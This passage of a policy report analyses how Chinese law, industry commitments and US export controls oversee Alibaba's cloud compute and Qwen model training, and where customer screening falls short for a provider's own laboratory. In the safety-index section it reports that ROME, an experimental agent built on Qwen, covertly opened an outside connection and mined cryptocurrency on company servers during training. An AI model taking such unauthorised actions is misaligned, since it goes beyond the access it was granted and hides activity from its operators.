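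This is a limited version of the know-your-customer checks researchers have proposed, because Article 26 does not require Alibaba to find out who ultimately owns a customer or what the customer plans to use the compute for. The duty arises when an operator makes an agreement with a user, so it adds no check when the user is Alibaba's own laboratory.

Article 23's record-keeping rules cover networks that train Qwen as well as those that serve customers. Operators must monitor and record how their networks run, and keep the logs for at least six months. But the purpose is to protect networks from attacks and data leaks, and the article does not require records of how many chips a job used or whether it was training a model. If an authority became worried about a model a year after its training, Alibaba might also have deleted the logs by then.

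Alibaba must help the police and state security agencies when they lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes (Article 30), and cooperate with inspections by the internet regulator (Article 51). An agency that saw a threat to national security could probably use these powers to demand the records of a Qwen training run, but it would first have to know there was something to ask about. Operators must report some events without being asked, mainly security incidents, product flaws and banned content, and an ordinary training run is none of these.

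The fines are tiny for a company of Alibaba's size. The highest fine for failing to protect a network is 10 million yuan, for cases as serious as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. Alibaba's cloud business took in that much about every 22 minutes in July–September 2026. Losing a license would do Alibaba far more harm, and authorities can revoke one in serious cases of providing services without identity checks.

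A company needs a telecommunications license for "internet data center business" to sell cloud services in China. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees this business and can add to the rules that govern it. On December 4, 2026, the ministry published a notice on billing for data center services, including cloud, compute and tokens, Xinhua reported. The notice requires companies to set up internal rules for producing, storing and displaying billing data. Local regulators will look for inaccurate bills through automated monitoring, technical spot checks or reports from the companies.

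The ministry wants to protect customers from wrong or unclear bills, not to find dangerous training runs. But it also plans to explore a common billing unit, and more reliable and comparable bills would make it easier to add up one customer's compute use across several clouds. Such bills would help less with Qwen, because Alibaba may assign servers to its laboratories without recording a sale.

The Cybersecurity Law's ordinary duties cover networks in mainland China. If Alibaba trained a Qwen model on rented chips in Malaysia, Article 23 would not require the Malaysian data center to keep logs.

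### What the state knows about Alibaba's compute

Chinese authorities collect data on computing capacity. In January 2025, Shanghai's economy and information technology commission, acting on an order from the industry ministry, told operators to register every computing center with more than 100 standard racks on a national platform (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, enough for about 125 to 170 AI chips at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each. A cluster of 10,000 chips would draw 60 to 80 times that much power.

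Three national agencies ordered a second, more detailed survey in 2025. In its April 2025 notice, Shanghai told cloud companies, among others, to report their investment, computing capacity, number of chips and the share of those chips made in China. The notice covered data centers that were running, under construction or planned. If other provinces collected the same information, the government knows much better than outsiders how many AI chips Alibaba has in mainland China. The items listed did not include who used the chips or for what.

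The ministry is now automating this work. In January 2026 it ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 mainland provinces and at "key" computing companies by the end of the year, China Central Television reported. The broadcaster did not name the companies, but Alibaba Cloud, as China's largest cloud provider, is an obvious candidate. The stated aim is to match the supply of computing power with demand, which requires data on how much capacity exists and how much of it is in use, but not on which model a cluster is training.

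A separate plan by the ministry to link computing resources called for leading companies to connect their "public" computing power by 2026, using common identification codes, so that customers could find and use capacity across providers. A 2026 Shanghai notice invited organizations to build exchanges for particular industries, with codes issued by a central national node. The plan covers capacity that companies offer to others, so it would probably exclude machines that Alibaba reserves for Qwen.

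### Duties as a model developer

The main rules for AI developers are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to the Library of Congress (2023). The phrase covers services that could influence what large numbers of people think or do, which in practice includes general chatbots such as the Qwen app. An earlier draft would have required an assessment of every generative AI service offered to the public.

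Article 17 also requires developers to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This filing is mostly descriptive, and under the rules on algorithms a company can submit it up to ten working days after a service starts. The security assessment is more demanding and comes before launch. The company tests its model and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests before passing the case to the central office in Beijing.

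The assessment is mostly about content and data. A technical document of February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced with much the same approach, lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy. The main tests work as follows:

- Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
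- The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set of questions it ought to answer.

The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack on its own or resist human control. A model with dangerous abilities could therefore pass if its answers to the test questions were acceptable. The refusal tests may catch some requests for dangerous help, but they measure what the model says to an ordinary user, not what it can do when someone removes its safeguards.

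A developer that plans to launch a public service has to consider the data rules when choosing its training text. But the regulator sees the evidence only when the developer applies, after it has a working model. According to guides for applicants by Chinese compliance consultants, applicants also report the computing resources they used for training. If so, the regulator may learn roughly how Alibaba trained a public Qwen model, but too late to intervene in the training.

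Alibaba let selected users test its first chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, from April 2023 but did not open it to the general public until September, after the Measures had taken effect. The state controlled when the public could use the model but did not control whether Alibaba could train it.

A model for internal use needs no such assessment. Article 2, as translated in ETO AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) also reads the Measures as excluding research and internal applications. Alibaba could therefore train a model much larger than Qwen4-Max and use it to write code, design chips or produce training data for other models without filing anything under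 the Measures. The same wording would also exempt a model that Alibaba offered only to users abroad.

General laws on cybersecurity and personal data still apply to an internal model. They would cover cases where it leaked private information or broke into another company's network, but they do not require anyone to check its abilities beforehand.

Open weights are a harder case because the Measures regulate services, and a downloadable file is not obviously a service. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights shortly before the Measures took effect and more than a month before it opened the chatbot to everyone. A company that builds a public chatbot in China on Qwen's weights has its own duties under the Measures, but someone who runs the weights privately does not.

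### Influence outside the written rules

The state's informal influence is best documented for chips. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, an Nvidia chip made for China. The later condition that companies use their H200s only for training is another example. Such guidance affects how fast Alibaba can train a model and on which chips, but involves no review of the model's safety.

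Authorities have also intervened directly in the cloud business. In late 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and reported it to the foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry heard about the flaw from another source roughly two weeks later and suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. Alibaba Cloud replied that it had not recognized the flaw's severity at first and would improve its reporting. The ministry was evidently willing to punish China's largest cloud provider for reporting late, so the company would probably take a duty to report training runs seriously if one existed.

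Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law also lets provincial and national authorities summon the head of a network operator when they find a significant security risk, and the operator must then fix the problem. In July 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that Shanghai authorities had called in Alibaba executives for talks over the theft of a huge police database hosted on the company's cloud.

In January 2023, the Financial Times reported that a fund linked to China's internet regulator had taken a 1% stake in a subsidiary of Alibaba's digital media division. Investors call such stakes "golden shares" because they can come with a board seat and influence far beyond their size. This one concerned online content, and there is no public evidence of a similar stake in Alibaba Cloud or the Qwen laboratories.

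Alibaba has reason to take informal requests seriously. In April 2021, the market regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominance in online shopping. That was 1,820 times the highest fine for failing to protect a network. Alibaba accepted the penalty.

Other claims about state influence rest on inference. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, attended a meeting between President Xi Jinping and business leaders on February 17, 2025, a week before Alibaba announced its 380 billion yuan pledge. Officials may have encouraged the pledge, but Alibaba gave commercial reasons for it and had probably begun preparing a plan of that size well before the meeting.

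The claim that the government could stop a Qwen training run is also an inference. Alibaba would almost certainly obey such an order, because the state controls its licenses and chip imports. But Chinese authorities are not publicly known to have stopped any company's training run over safety concerns, so it is unclear which agency would act or what would prompt it.

### Alibaba's safety commitments

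In December 2024, Alibaba and 16 other Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments organized by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The signatories promised to test their models for serious risks, set up safety teams, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can and cannot do. Unlike the Measures, the commitments cover development and are not limited to public services. But they are voluntary and set no level of compute or ability at which a company must stop training or notify anyone.

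A national standards committee issued the government's broader guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework is also not binding, but it covers risks that the content tests largely miss, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons and loss of human control over AI.

Several Western developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Alibaba had none by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), though it has safety staff in both the Qwen team and the group's security department. In September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight models that classify prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. Developers can use these models to filter a chatbot's output, but filtering does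 not show what the underlying model can do.

Alibaba publishes little about safety tests, which is not unusual among Chinese companies. Leading Chinese developers disclose results for only a small part of their releases, according to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters report. Companies may run tests they do not publish, so limited disclosure is only weak evidence of poor testing.

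### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade leading AI companies twice a year. In July 2026, Alibaba Cloud received a D-, with 0.87 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. It came sixth of nine companies, just behind its Chinese competitor Z.ai, which scored 0.88. Anthropic came first with a C+.

| Area | Alibaba's grade | Main reasons or evidence |
|---|---|---|
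| Risk assessment | F | Little or no published testing for dangerous abilities |
| Current harms | C- | Better benchmark results than expected; openness about its models' tendency to misbehave |
| Safety frameworks | D- | No framework; some credit for signing commitments and having safety teams |
| Existential safety | F | Little sign of a plan for controlling far more capable AI |
| Governance and accountability | D- | No published whistleblower policy; a case of retaliation |
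| Information sharing | D | No reply to the institute's survey, one of ten indicators |

The retaliation case concerned a person who had reported a sexual assault. This was probably the employee who accused a manager in 2021. Alibaba later dismissed that employee, saying she had spread falsehoods that damaged the company. The reviewers considered the case relevant to whether employees would feel safe reporting a dangerous model, although it has no direct connection to AI.

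Under current harms, the reviewers also credited Alibaba with properly handling an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission. The agent was probably ROME, an experimental agent built on a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers reported that during reinforcement learning, ROME opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside computer and used some of the server's chips to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the traffic, and the researchers at first suspected an ordinary security breach.

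The ROME case is the best public evidence that Alibaba's cloud can detect a problem in the group's own training. But the firewall checked for suspicious network traffic, and would not have flagged a run for being very large or for producing a model with dangerous abilities. The incident is public only because the researchers chose to describe it.

Alibaba scored slightly higher in December 2025, at 0.98, but ranked last of eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It then rose in the ranking because xAI and DeepSeek lost more points than Alibaba did and a newcomer, the French company Mistral, scored lower. The July edition used evidence up to June 3, 2026, so it does not cover Qwen3.8-Max or Qwen4-Max.

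The index has weaknesses as a measure of Alibaba's safety. It relies mainly on public documents, so its reviewers cannot easily tell whether a company does little safety work or just doesn't disclose it. Some indicators also suit Western companies better, such as participation in a reporting program of the G7, which China does not belong to. Another rewards companies for endorsing a statement, organized by the institute itself, against building superintelligence.

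The institute tried to correct for national differences by giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, and its panel included Yi Zeng, a professor in Beijing. The reviewers concluded that Alibaba's rating largely reflected the Chinese rules it must follow rather than safety leadership of its own. They recommended that the company publish a full safety framework and a whistleblower policy, and do more safety research than regulation requires.

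Alibaba could have used the survey to correct or add to the record, but did not return it. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return it either, while Z.ai did. Alibaba has responded publicly on one subject that the index covers, denying US allegations that it supports the Chinese military. Those allegations matter more for its access to American chips than for its grade.

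## What US export rules require of Alibaba and its suppliers

Two US rules from 2026 govern most of Alibaba's access to advanced American AI chips. The first took effect on January 15 and allows US officials to license sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China if the buyers screen the people who use the chips remotely. Under this rule, Alibaba screens its cloud customers and is responsible for its own laboratories. The second took effect on November 19 and requires a license for data centers anywhere that give Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips can provide. Foreign data center companies have to screen Alibaba under this rule. Neither rule requires safety tests for the models trained on the chips.

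### Which chips the January rule covers

Until January 2026, the US Commerce Department reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refused them unless there was a strong reason to approve them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, replaced this with case-by-case review for some chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Approval is discretionary, so the department can still refuse an application that meets every condition.

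Eligibility depends mainly on a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations a second × length of each number in bits

An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but those numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same.

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies with a TPP of about 20,900, but Nvidia's newer B200 is excluded because its TPP is about 36,000. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a manufacturer cannot design a new chip for China and sell it under the rule.

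To protect American customers, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay their orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for them. The total TPP of the product it ships to China and Macau can't exceed half the total TPP of that product it has shipped to US customers. An independent US laboratory must also check every shipment, usually by testing a sample, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application.

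### What the buyer has to promise

Other conditions concern the buyer and anyone who uses the chips over a network:

- Military users, military intelligence agencies and organizations on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, may not have remote access to the chips.
- The buyer must describe the know-your-customer (KYC) procedures it uses to keep them out, and the exporter must pass this description to BIS.
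- The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users who rent the chips as infrastructure as a service (IaaS) and are in, or belong to a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
- A buyer that rents out computing power may not give barred users access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips.
- Such a buyer also may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to users whom the license application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
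- The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

This screening is closer to what AI governance researchers have proposed than the identity checks in China's Cybersecurity Law are. A cloud company has to consider who owns a customer and whether the customer has military ties. But the rule sets no FLOP threshold and doesn't require anyone to report a large training run. The conditions are the same whether a licensed buyer uses all its H200s for one huge model or for a thousand small jobs.

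### How the conditions apply to Alibaba

If Alibaba buys H200s, it writes the description of its know-your-customer (KYC) procedures. The exporter, probably Nvidia, sends the description to BIS, and officials from BIS and other agencies decide whether to approve the sale. The procedures can screen outside customers, since Alibaba can investigate a company's owners and refuse to serve it. But the same group buys the chips, runs the cloud and trains Qwen, so for Qwen, Alibaba can only promise that it is not a military user and will follow the conditions of the approval.

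The license review is an outside check on Alibaba, but it comes before delivery. BIS can confirm the certifications later by any method it considers appropriate, but in practice US officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data center in mainland China.

The list of remote users is difficult for a public cloud because the exporter submits it with the application, but the cloud gains new customers all the time. China is one of the eight countries, so the list would have to include every Chinese company that rents an H200 server from Alibaba. Alibaba could solve this by renting the chips to a few named customers or keeping them for itself. Keeping them would involve the least paperwork, so the rule may encourage Alibaba to use H200s for Qwen. The Chinese government's condition that companies use their H200s only for training has a similar effect.

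The ban on access to trained algorithms also applies to models offered as a service. If Alibaba trained a Qwen model on licensed H200s, it would have to keep barred users out of the paid service and perhaps out of the Qwen app. It can do this fairly well for corporate accounts, but it would have much more trouble identifying a military researcher who signs up with a personal phone number.

### Whether Alibaba could publish a model trained on licensed chips

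Publishing the weights of a Qwen model trained on licensed H200s appears to conflict with the January rule. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so Alibaba could not name the recipients in advance or keep military users from downloading it. This is an interpretation of the rule's wording, not a decision by BIS.

There are arguments against this interpretation. BIS can authorize a transfer, and US export controls generally do not apply to information that anyone can obtain freely. The officials who drafted the condition may also have been thinking only of private transfers. But the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced, controlled the weights of some very large models and expressly excluded open-weight ones. The 2026 condition has no such exception.

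The condition also applies only if the buyer or another user of the chips provides IaaS. A Chinese laboratory with no cloud business could apparently buy the same chips for its own research and publish the results. Alibaba would face a stricter condition because it rents out servers, even if it never rented out the H200s. This odd result suggests that the drafters did not have in mind a cloud company with its own laboratory.

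Alibaba could avoid the problem by training its open models on older Nvidia chips or on T-Head's Zhenwu chips, since the condition covers only chips sold under these licenses. It could also train a large closed model on H200s and use that model's answers to train a smaller one on other hardware, so that the smaller model's weights would not be "trained on" H200s. Alibaba already uses larger Qwen models to train smaller ones.

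BIS would struggle to detect a violation because Alibaba does not disclose which chips it uses for each model. There is no evidence that the condition led Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed, and the company had kept most of its Max models closed before the rule existed.

### Accusations of military links and distillation

The bar on military users matters because US officials have accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had provided technical support for Chinese military operations against targets in the United States and given Chinese authorities access to customer data. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them "complete nonsense".

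In February 2026, the Pentagon posted a list of Chinese military companies that included Alibaba, then withdrew it the same day. Alibaba denied being a military company and threatened legal action. Alibaba is now on the list. The Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies, but the listing does not itself stop American companies from selling them chips. The Commerce Department also uses a separate definition of a military user.

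The Commerce Department evidently did not consider Alibaba a military user when it approved the sale of 75,000 chips to the company, but those approvals don't show how the department would treat a new application.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused Alibaba and five other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July, according to a Reuters report in November.

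Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, which requires access to the American model rather than American chips. The distillation accusation could still hurt Alibaba's chances of getting chips, because officials who review applications case by case can consider it.

### Why the United States added the November rule

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that the 2023 license requirement for chips sent to Chinese companies' foreign sites was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig (2026). Its status had been unclear since May 2025, when the bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Quartz (2026), this raised the question of whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licenses.

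That requirement did not cover chips that a foreign company bought and rented out. Alibaba reportedly trained models on such chips in Southeast Asian data centers in 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to remote access to advanced chips. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides, directly or indirectly, a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China or its subsidiary. The rule also applies to Macau and the other members of Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries.

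The text of the new restrictions covers data centers "wherever located", so they apply based on where the customer is headquartered. A data center in Germany that rents enough chips to Alibaba is covered. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restrictions more narrowly, as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries themselves.

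The table compares how BIS reviews applications for the three places where Alibaba might use American chips.

| Where the chips would be | Who would own them | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's data centers in mainland China | Alibaba | Case by case for the H200 and similar or slower chips; presumption of denial for faster ones |
| Alibaba's data centers abroad | Alibaba | Presumption of denial under the January rule |
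| Another company's data center abroad | The foreign provider | Case by case, if the computing power for Chinese companies exceeds the threshold |

On paper, Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for Hangzhou than for its own buildings in Singapore.

### What 12 million TPP means in practice

A volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million TPP in total, according to the US law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The faster the chips, the fewer it takes to exceed this threshold.

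| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 or A800 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100, H800 or H200 | 15,840 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 |

Whatever the chip, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, that is 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. The main training of Qwen3-235B-A22B, at about 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would take:

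(4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>) ÷ (3 × 10<sup>17</sup>) = 1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about six months

Alibaba could perhaps finish in half that time if it did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. At 16 bits, training on 36 trillion tokens would take about 19 months for Qwen4-Max and more than two years for Qwen3.8-Max. A year of computing just under the threshold comes to about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Without a license, Alibaba could therefore run experiments, train small models and serve some users from a foreign site, but it could not train a competitive flagship there.

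The AI Diffusion Rule would have been less strict for small buyers. Kelley Drye (2025) says it exempted up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year for each recipient, which is about 1,700 H100s. The two limits are not directly comparable, since the older one counted chips delivered over a year and the new one counts computing power supplied to Chinese companies.

It is unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. BIS writes in one passage of computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, and in another of "companies". Under the first reading, a data center could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H100s each, but under the second it could serve only one. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be major subjects of public comment, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

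### Linked sites, ownership and changes of use

The threshold applies to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, so a provider cannot avoid the rule just by spreading the chips Alibaba uses over several buildings. Alibaba could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated companies. BIS might consider the sites linked if Alibaba connected them for one training run, but separate experiments would not need a connection.

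Providers must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Alibaba, and so do that subsidiary's own subsidiaries. The rule also covers computing power supplied "for" a Chinese company, so it should apply to a middleman who rents chips and passes the access on to one.

A data center can need a license after the chips have arrived. For example, if a Malaysian provider buys 5,000 H100s for local banks and later rents 1,000 of them to Alibaba, the provider, or whoever else makes the change, must then get a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Building the American chips into a foreign-made server does not remove this requirement, according to Morrison Foerster. Many other US export controls exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts.

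Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, 2026 to get a license, which makes the deadline February 17, 2027. A provider that continues without one will "face future export restrictions", which could limit its supply of new chips. That gives a company that plans to keep buying from Nvidia good reason to comply, though a company that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose.

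The clause may also apply to Alibaba as a provider. Its data centers abroad serve Chinese companies, including other parts of Alibaba Group. If any of these data centers uses more than about 2,400 older A100s to serve such companies, Alibaba would seem to need a license to continue, even though it bought the chips years ago. Alibaba has not published how many American chips it has at its foreign sites, so it is unclear whether any site exceeds the threshold.

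### Five countries and the chip factories

The rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which chips end up with a forbidden user. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, and Stan writes that the reports are monthly. The exemption does not cover renting to Chinese companies, so an American cloud provider in Malaysia would still need a license to give Alibaba more than 12 million TPP.

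Non-American providers in these countries will now need a license for new chips even if they have no Chinese customers, so BIS can ask about their plans before the chips ship.

The rule also affects T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a design is a restricted AI chip for data centers unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now given factories fewer ways to show this when the designer or its owner is based in a country subject to the license requirement. Because T-Head belongs to a Chinese company, it may have more trouble getting chips made at factories outside China that follow US rules. The change could also affect the general-purpose server processors T-Head designs.

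### The exemption for recommender systems

The November license requirement for data centers does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what each user sees on shopping and social media sites. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares an important part of Alibaba's business, because Taobao, Tmall and its overseas shopping sites all depend on recommendations. It does not cover training Qwen or running the Qwen app.

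The distinction will be hard to check because a provider normally cannot see what its rented chips are calculating, and large recommender systems also need training. Alibaba could tell a provider that 2,000 H100s were for shopping recommendations and use some of them for Qwen. To tell the difference, the provider would need access to technical records, or at least a detailed explanation.

For some systems, the exemption may cover only part of the computing. If Taobao used a Qwen model to choose products for shoppers, running the model might qualify, but training the same model for general use presumably would not.

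### Whether BIS has the legal authority

The main legal objection to the November rule is that BIS once said cloud computing was outside its export rules. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer sends a job and receives the result, but no chip or software crosses a border. Providers could therefore rent computing power to companies that could not have imported the machines.

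The reply is that the rule regulates the chips, not the rental service. BIS has long required licenses for exports when the exporter knows the item will be put to a forbidden use, and it calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. In Wiley's view, the rule narrows the earlier position without fully reversing it. BIS's three earlier opinions on cloud providers may also carry limited weight. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes them as explanations of how the rules applied to particular facts, not as a policy for all cloud computing.

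BIS's authority looks weakest for chips that were already abroad. If a Malaysian company legally bought H100s in 2024 and rents them to Alibaba in 2027, the chips stay where they are. BIS can point to its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in how an item is used, but a court might find that reading too broad. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of past deployments that served Chinese companies "significant but contestable".

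Congress could settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but House passage alone does not make it law. A company challenging the November rule could argue that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had the power. Supporters of the rule could answer that lawmakers often confirm an agency's existing power to remove doubt.

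An objection to the procedure is less promising because, as Johnson notes, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue the rule without asking for comments first. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan that, to the fellow's knowledge, this had never happened with a BIS rule before.

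### Whether BIS can enforce the rules

A provider is responsible only if it has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. US export law defines this to include awareness that such a use is highly probable, so a provider can't protect itself by refusing to look. But it may honestly fail to discover that a customer is acting for Alibaba, especially if the customer has local owners and a plausible business.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, made deals worth a reported $12 billion for Nvidia chips, and US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, according to Johnson. House Democrats have since asked for records of how officials handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

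Large rentals are easier to police than small ones because providers are likely to learn a lot about customers who spend so much. Renting 758 H100s at $2 an hour per chip, for example, costs about $13 million a year. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. This gives governments such as Malaysia's a reason to watch their data centers, which they can inspect far more easily than US officials can.

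The January rule is harder to enforce because the chips go to mainland China. If Alibaba let a barred customer use its H200s, BIS might hear of it from a whistleblower or an intelligence agency, but Alibaba would be serving the user directly, without a foreign provider as intermediary. BIS's main penalty would be to refuse future licenses, which is a weaker threat while the Chinese government is limiting H200 imports.

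### Whether the rules speed up the switch to Chinese chips

Critics argue that US chip controls create a protected market for Chinese manufacturers. Alibaba's reaction partly supports this. When Wu warned of possible investment cuts after the November rule, he also said Alibaba would rely more on Chinese computing power. Every order Alibaba moves from Nvidia to T-Head gives T-Head more money and experience for its next chip.

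Supporters think the delay justifies this drawback. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes and protect America's lead in AI, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Alibaba had begun switching to its own chips before the rule existed, so the rule probably sped up the switch.

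How much it helps T-Head depends on manufacturing. If mass production of the V900 goes well in 2027, Alibaba could replace rented foreign capacity fairly quickly.

Switching from Nvidia to Zhenwu chips would also reduce what US officials can require of Alibaba. A foreign provider that wants more Nvidia chips has to ask who its customers are, and H200s sold to Alibaba come with conditions on remote users and model weights. Neither rule would apply to a Qwen model trained on Zhenwu chips in Ulanqab.

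## What screening can and cannot do when the provider trains its own models

By screening its customers, Alibaba Cloud could alert a government that a start-up is training a very large model on its servers. Screening works much less well when the Qwen laboratory trains the model, because the people who would report the run and could stop it work for the company that wants the model. Alibaba can measure its own runs more accurately than a customer's, but no outsider routinely sees the measurements. The most promising remedy is probably a law requiring owners of large clusters to report their biggest jobs, with inspectors to check the reports. Neither China nor the United States has such a law in force.

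### What the proposals say about in-house training

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how the United States could have cloud companies check their customers, much as banks do. The checks would begin at roughly the compute used for models such as GPT-4, so only a handful of customers would face them. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their own AI computing in the same way, but they left this to further research.

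Their account of banking shows that separating the provider from the customer isn't enough to make the provider report the customer. US banks were independent of their customers all along, but regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985. The banks had little reason to report customers, and few complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

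In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies take a larger role by securing AI models, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. They listed Alibaba among the largest providers and argued that a company should not escape the rules by classifying its computing as internal. They warned that a provider and developer in the same company have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggested remedies such as outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes, operating licenses and direct inspections, but did not design a complete system for in-house training.

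A law can miss in-house training because of how it defines a customer. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, which followed the 2023 executive order, defines a customer as someone who contracts with a cloud provider for an account. A laboratory inside the cloud company may have no such contract, while one in a separate subsidiary might, so coverage could depend on how the group is structured. The proposed rule was for US providers, but a Chinese rule with the same definition would have the same gap.

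*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates customer checks as technically straightforward for a single provider but identifies other limits. A cloud's records do not cover machines that developers run on their own premises, and a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among several others.

*Beyond Training* (2026) considers extending the checks to inference. This would suit Qwen better in one respect, because most users of a finished model are outside Alibaba. Alibaba can identify an account that uses Qwen4-Max and close it. But inference involves huge numbers of small, often automated requests, which are harder to judge than one long training job. The review also cites an argument that capable open-weight models make checks by cloud providers partly obsolete, and Qwen3.8-Max is such a model.

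### The five steps, for a customer and for Qwen

Egan and Heim propose that the provider verify an outside company's identity by collecting the names of its directors and owners and checking them against government registers, which could expose a hidden owner. The same check on the Qwen laboratory would show that its owner is Alibaba, the provider itself.

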